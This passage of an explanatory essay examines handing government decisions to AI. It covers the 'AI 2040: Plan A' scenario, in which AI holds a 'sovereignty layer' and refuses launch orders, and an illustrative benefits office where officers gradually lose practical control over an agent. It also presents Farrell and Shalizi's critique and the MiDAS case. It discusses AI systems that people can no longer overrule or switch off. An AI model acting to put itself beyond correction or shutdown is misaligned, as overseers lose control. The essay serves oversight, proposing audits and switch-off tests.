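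Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres, which hold an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human minds, keep it in guarded data centres, and use it to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once they are very certain of success, they give AI systems the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions, but if one of them tries to launch nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

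Alexander's reason is that once AI is trustworthy, the main remaining dangers come from people, who may break treaties or start wars. The 2040 date is speculative, and he would let the AI systems wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts the plan's politics and asks why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it with private companies instead of taking them over. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, another reader questions whether AI systems would be good enough at philosophy to settle moral problems such as what counts as torture. One of the scenario's authors replies that "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point", but agrees that this competence may not arise by default and wishes the team had thought about it more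 carefully. The scenario's schedule also gives most citizens little time to understand the change, let alone consent to it, because people begin to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over control in 2040.

The two layers are also hard to separate. An AI that can refuse an unjustified launch has to decide which launches are justified, and it might have to judge whether an order given after a disputed election amounts to a coup. If a handover means that people can no longer overrule a system, stop it or reverse its decisions, this is a handover even if everything goes well. Some philosophers would add that people at the mercy of a stronger party are dominated even if it never uses its power.

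### An office that decides benefit claims

A handover can also begin with decisions much smaller than a nuclear launch. For example, an office might have 40 officers who decide 2,000 benefit claims a week, spending 48 minutes on each. It introduces a language-model agent in three stages. At first the agent advises an officer who has already read the file. Later it drafts the decision, and an officer edits and signs it. Finally, its decision takes effect after two days unless an officer objects. Each change saves money, and the agent improves throughout. The figures below are illustrative and assume that officers reverse only wrong decisions.

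| | Agent advises | Agent drafts | Agent decides unless someone objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Officer time per claim | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Agent's wrong decisions per week | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions that officers reverse | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| Claims the office could decide without the agent | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |

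The agent's mistakes fall by more than half from the first stage to the last, but nearly twice as many reach claimants because the officers have almost stopped catching them. A manager who looked only at reversals would see them fall from 8 percent of claims to 0.2 percent and might conclude that the agent had become nearly perfect.

The officers keep legal authority in all three stages. They start to lose practical control in the second, when they read the agent's account of a claim before forming their own. By the third, they can still overrule the agent on any one claim but not on most of them. If the office switched the agent off, it would fall behind by 1,900 claims a week. If hiring and training new officers took six months, about 49,000 people would be waiting for a decision by then. The minister could lawfully order the agent switched off, but that backlog would be a strong reason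 not to.

Courts do not always accept a person's formal approval as proof that the person made the decision. EU law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

The office can measure how much control it still has:

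- **Reversals compared with errors.** A separate team decides a random sample of claims from scratch, which gives the agent's true error rate. The office can also slip known errors into the drafts. Officers who catch 5 of 100 are not reviewing the agent's work in any useful sense.
- **Time per review.** If reading a typical file takes 15 minutes and officers approve decisions in 2.4, they cannot have read the files.
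- **Ability to work without the agent.** The office switches it off for a week, without warning, and counts the claims it decides.
- **Ability to change the rules.** The minister orders a new rule, and auditors record how long it takes to reach the decisions and whether the office needs the supplier's permission.

Keeping control may not cost much money. Having officers always decide a tenth of claims without the agent would take four full-time staff. This would preserve their skills and supply the comparison sample, though the office would still need many more people in an emergency. If offices across a government ran these tests and kept passing them for years as AI improved, that would be good evidence against gradual disempowerment, at least within the state.

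### Whether machines can run a bureaucracy

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can replace bureaucracy at all. Some writers imagine one vast AI system, or millions of agents, carrying out a leader's orders without the distortions that human officials introduce. Farrell and Shalizi think these writers misunderstand what officials do.

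Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US government job programme, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A machine can optimise only after someone has put such goals on one scale. At the benefits office, one version of the agent might wrongly refuse 40 people a week and wrongly pay 90, while another wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly pays 30. The first is better if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment, and data about claims can't show whether it is. A minister could decide how much worse a refusal is, but deciding it once wouldn't replace the work of officials. Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on the political scientist Herbert Simon, argue that officials at every level keep revising both their goals and their methods as new cases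 arrive.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to game the new system. China's leaders judged provincial officials by measures such as economic growth, so the officials manipulated the statistics. If the leaders turn to reports from a language model, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to shape the documents it reads. Managers in a benefits office might describe difficult claims as "withdrawn", and advice websites would soon tell applicants which phrases make the AI agent more likely to approve a claim.

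Their third point concerns coordination. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that orders from the top are only the visible part of coordination, and that much of the rest happens when people adjust to each other. A benefits officer might phone the housing department to delay an eviction while a claim is pending, though no rule requires it. She may also change her understanding of the policy when she meets a case the rules don't cover, whereas an algorithm may apply its existing categories with misplaced confidence. Like any summary, the AI agent's picture of a claim leaves out details, and the officer may not be able to tell which.

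Farrell and Shalizi expect language models in government to be very good at translating between departments that use different jargon and at combining records scattered across many offices. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy with language models will be "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents hope".

These objections are persuasive against the idea of a perfectly obedient machine state. They also weaken the case that an AI-assisted coup would be easy, since a leader who replaced his officials with AI might no longer know what was happening in the provinces. If AI makes offices work worse, competition gives them less reason to adopt it, which removes part of Kulveit and colleagues' third step.

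People can lose control to a system even if it works badly. When a trade-off can't be settled by calculation, an office that stops discussing it and leaves it to an agent is still making a choice. That choice depends on how the agent happens to weigh the competing goals, which may be hard for anyone to find out. Citizens don't gain control of a system just because leaders struggle to control it.

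How long a bad handover lasts depends on who notices. From 2013 to 2015, a Michigan computer program called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud, often with no employee involved. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated decisions and found 93 percent wrong. People who had lost money complained and sued, and the state stopped the practice and repaid many of them. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance, and here it worked, but it took about two years to stop a system that was almost always wrong. An agent that is wrong in 4 percent of cases, mostly about people who never appeal, could continue for much longer.
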